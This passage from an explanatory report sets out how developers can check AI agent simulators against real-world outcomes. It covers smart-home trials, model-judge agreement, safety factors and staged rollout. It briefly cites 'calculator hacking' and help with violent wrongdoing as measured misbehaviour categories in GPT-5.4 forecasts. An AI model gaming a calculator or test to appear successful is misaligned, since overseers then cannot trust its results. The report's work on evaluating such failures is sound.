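The profile gave a better forecast than the average rate in all 11 sessions, eight of which were in the second test. Trusting the simulated pass gave the worst forecast in both tests. However, the second test's sessions all took place on one day and six of them produced identical results, so they provide much less evidence than eight independent tests would.

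In the second test, the simple record of device delays beat the profile in seven of the eight sessions. The researchers had used curtains to control the light in the room. They suggest that a record of past delays works best when conditions stay constant. For a company, this suggests logging how each of its real tools behaves before building anything more elaborate. For example, if a payment service normally takes two seconds to update, the developer can put that delay into the simulation.

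### Why a second simulator added nothing

Zhan and colleagues tested whether requiring passes from two simulators would catch false clearances, using a second smart-home simulator, S5-HES, and 160 stored trials from the real home. The two simulators produced the same pass-or-fail result in every trial where both could produce one.

S5-HES advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not give a result for the 40 trials with the shortest delay. Of the 160 trials that SimuHome passed, 30 (18.75%) failed visibly in the real home, compared with 21 (17.5%) of the 120 that both simulators passed. Requiring both to pass lowered the failure rate by 1.25 points only because S5-HES gave no result for those 40 trials. Two simulators that leave out the same delay will agree however long that delay is.

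Model judges have a similar weakness. After Gupta and colleagues improved the instructions for judging replacement cards, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The judge model Nubank used still matched the human analysts in only 82% of cases on that criterion. Agreement between models shows that the instructions are clear, but a developer still needs people or real records to check whether the verdicts are right.

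### When to clear, abstain or escalate

Zhan and colleagues end each audit with one of three decisions. They clear a simulated pass if real evidence supports it, abstain if the evidence isn't good enough to judge, and escalate if such passes have failed in the real home. In their trials, they could clear a claim that a light will be off after settling, but would escalate a claim that it will be off within a tenth of a second. They abstained on the order in which several lights changed, because the camera was too slow to capture it.

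The developer still has to set the highest acceptable risk. If the agent has no failures in 240 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.25% by the rule of three, which would meet a limit of 2% but not one of 1%. For the refund agent, the payment provider's records could serve as independent evidence of what the agent did.

The failure rates should not be applied to other settings, because the main results come from one home and the risk profile was tested on only one type of task. In 200 trials of switching lamps at two other sites, an office and a second home with different devices, there were no false clearances in either the software's reports or the settled result. The devices at those sites report a change only after confirming it, which removes the delay that caused trouble in the first home. However, the cameras there were too slow to check for sub-second failures, and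 the risk profile was not tested at either site. The study supports a general method for checking a simulator, but it does not estimate how often a customer-service simulator will wrongly clear an agent.

### Safety factors

When no paired trials exist, a developer can allow for the simulator's errors by assuming that the real failure rate is higher than the simulated one. Reid and colleagues propose estimating the failure rate in deployment as p × n, where p is the simulated failure rate and n is a safety factor. The factor should be small for a well-tested simulation of a restricted setting and large for a complex one, but this guidance doesn't include a specific value for n.

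OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts show what effect different safety factors would have had. The counts below are calculated from the forecast and production rates that Williams and colleagues published for 20 categories. OpenAI did not use safety factors in this way. The last two columns assume a release rule, invented for this example, that holds the model back for any category in which p × n is more than twice the previous model's production rate. After the release, the rate more than doubled in five categories and did not in the other 15.

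| Safety factor n | Categories still underestimated, of 20 | Correctly held back, of 5 | Wrongly held back, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| 21 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

A factor of 3 still underestimates three categories: calculator hacking, extremism and, very slightly, emotional reliance. A factor of 5 underestimates only calculator hacking. Correcting that underestimate as well takes a factor of 21, but the rule would then hold the model back in every category.

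Setting the factor too high is a problem even for a developer who cares only about safety, because holding back the new model keeps the old one in use. With a factor of 5, the rule would have flagged GPT-5.4 for helping with violent wrongdoing, even though it did so about a third less often than GPT-5.2. When nearly every category triggers a warning, developers also can't use the warnings to decide where to look. In this example, raising the factor n from 3 to 5 catches no more real increases and adds four false alarms.

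Multiplying by a factor cannot correct a simulated rate of zero, and SimuHome found no failures in 240 trials. A developer can instead apply the factor to the upper bound from the rule of three. That bound is 1.25% here, so the factor would have to be 14 to reach the 17.5% that the camera recorded. A factor is also unsuitable for common failures. If the refund agent fails 20% of simulated requests, a factor of 5 gives a predicted failure rate of 100%.

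### How to justify a factor

The best way to choose n is to use a record of how far earlier forecasts fell short and the loss from each kind of mistake. If wrongly clearing a version causes a loss C and wrongly holding one back causes a loss H, holding back has the lower expected loss when the probability that the real rate exceeds the limit is greater than H/(H + C). The developer should therefore choose n so that real rates exceeded p × n in about H/(H + C) of past forecasts.

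Suppose a wrong clearance is nine times as bad as a wrong delay, so the acceptable share, H/(H + C), is 10%. If a new forecast is drawn from the same distribution as OpenAI's 20, it has a 2/21 chance, or about 10%, of falling short by more than the second-worst of them did, which gives a factor of about 3.5. If a wrong clearance is 19 times as bad, the acceptable share is 5%, and the factor rises to 21, the worst case among the 20. That increase depends on a single category, so 20 forecasts are too few to support a factor for very harmful violations. They also come from one release and one simulated environment, which makes them less informative than 20 independent forecasts.

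A developer can also estimate the factor by multiplying the errors from each cause. In OpenAI's study, the simulated environment alone lowered GPT-5.2's harassment rate by a factor of 1.5, and changes in traffic accounted for errors of up to about 2.5×. Their product, about 3.7, would have easily covered the error in GPT-5.4's predicted harassment rate. This method misses errors that affect only the candidate, so a candidate with new tools needs a larger factor.

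A small live release can replace the assumed factor with a measured one. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to an isolated test environment, then to a limited pilot, then to full release with monitoring, and investigating any discrepancy before moving on. Nubank starts new versions on 1% to 5% of traffic. For the kitchen shop, 1% of 10,000 daily requests is 100 runs a day, enough to measure the completion rate to within 3 percentage points in a week. A violation that occurs in 20 of every 100,000 runs would appear about once in 50 days, and measuring its rate to within a factor of two would take more than a year. For violations that rare, the shop would still have to rely on the simulated rate and the assumed factor when deciding on full release.
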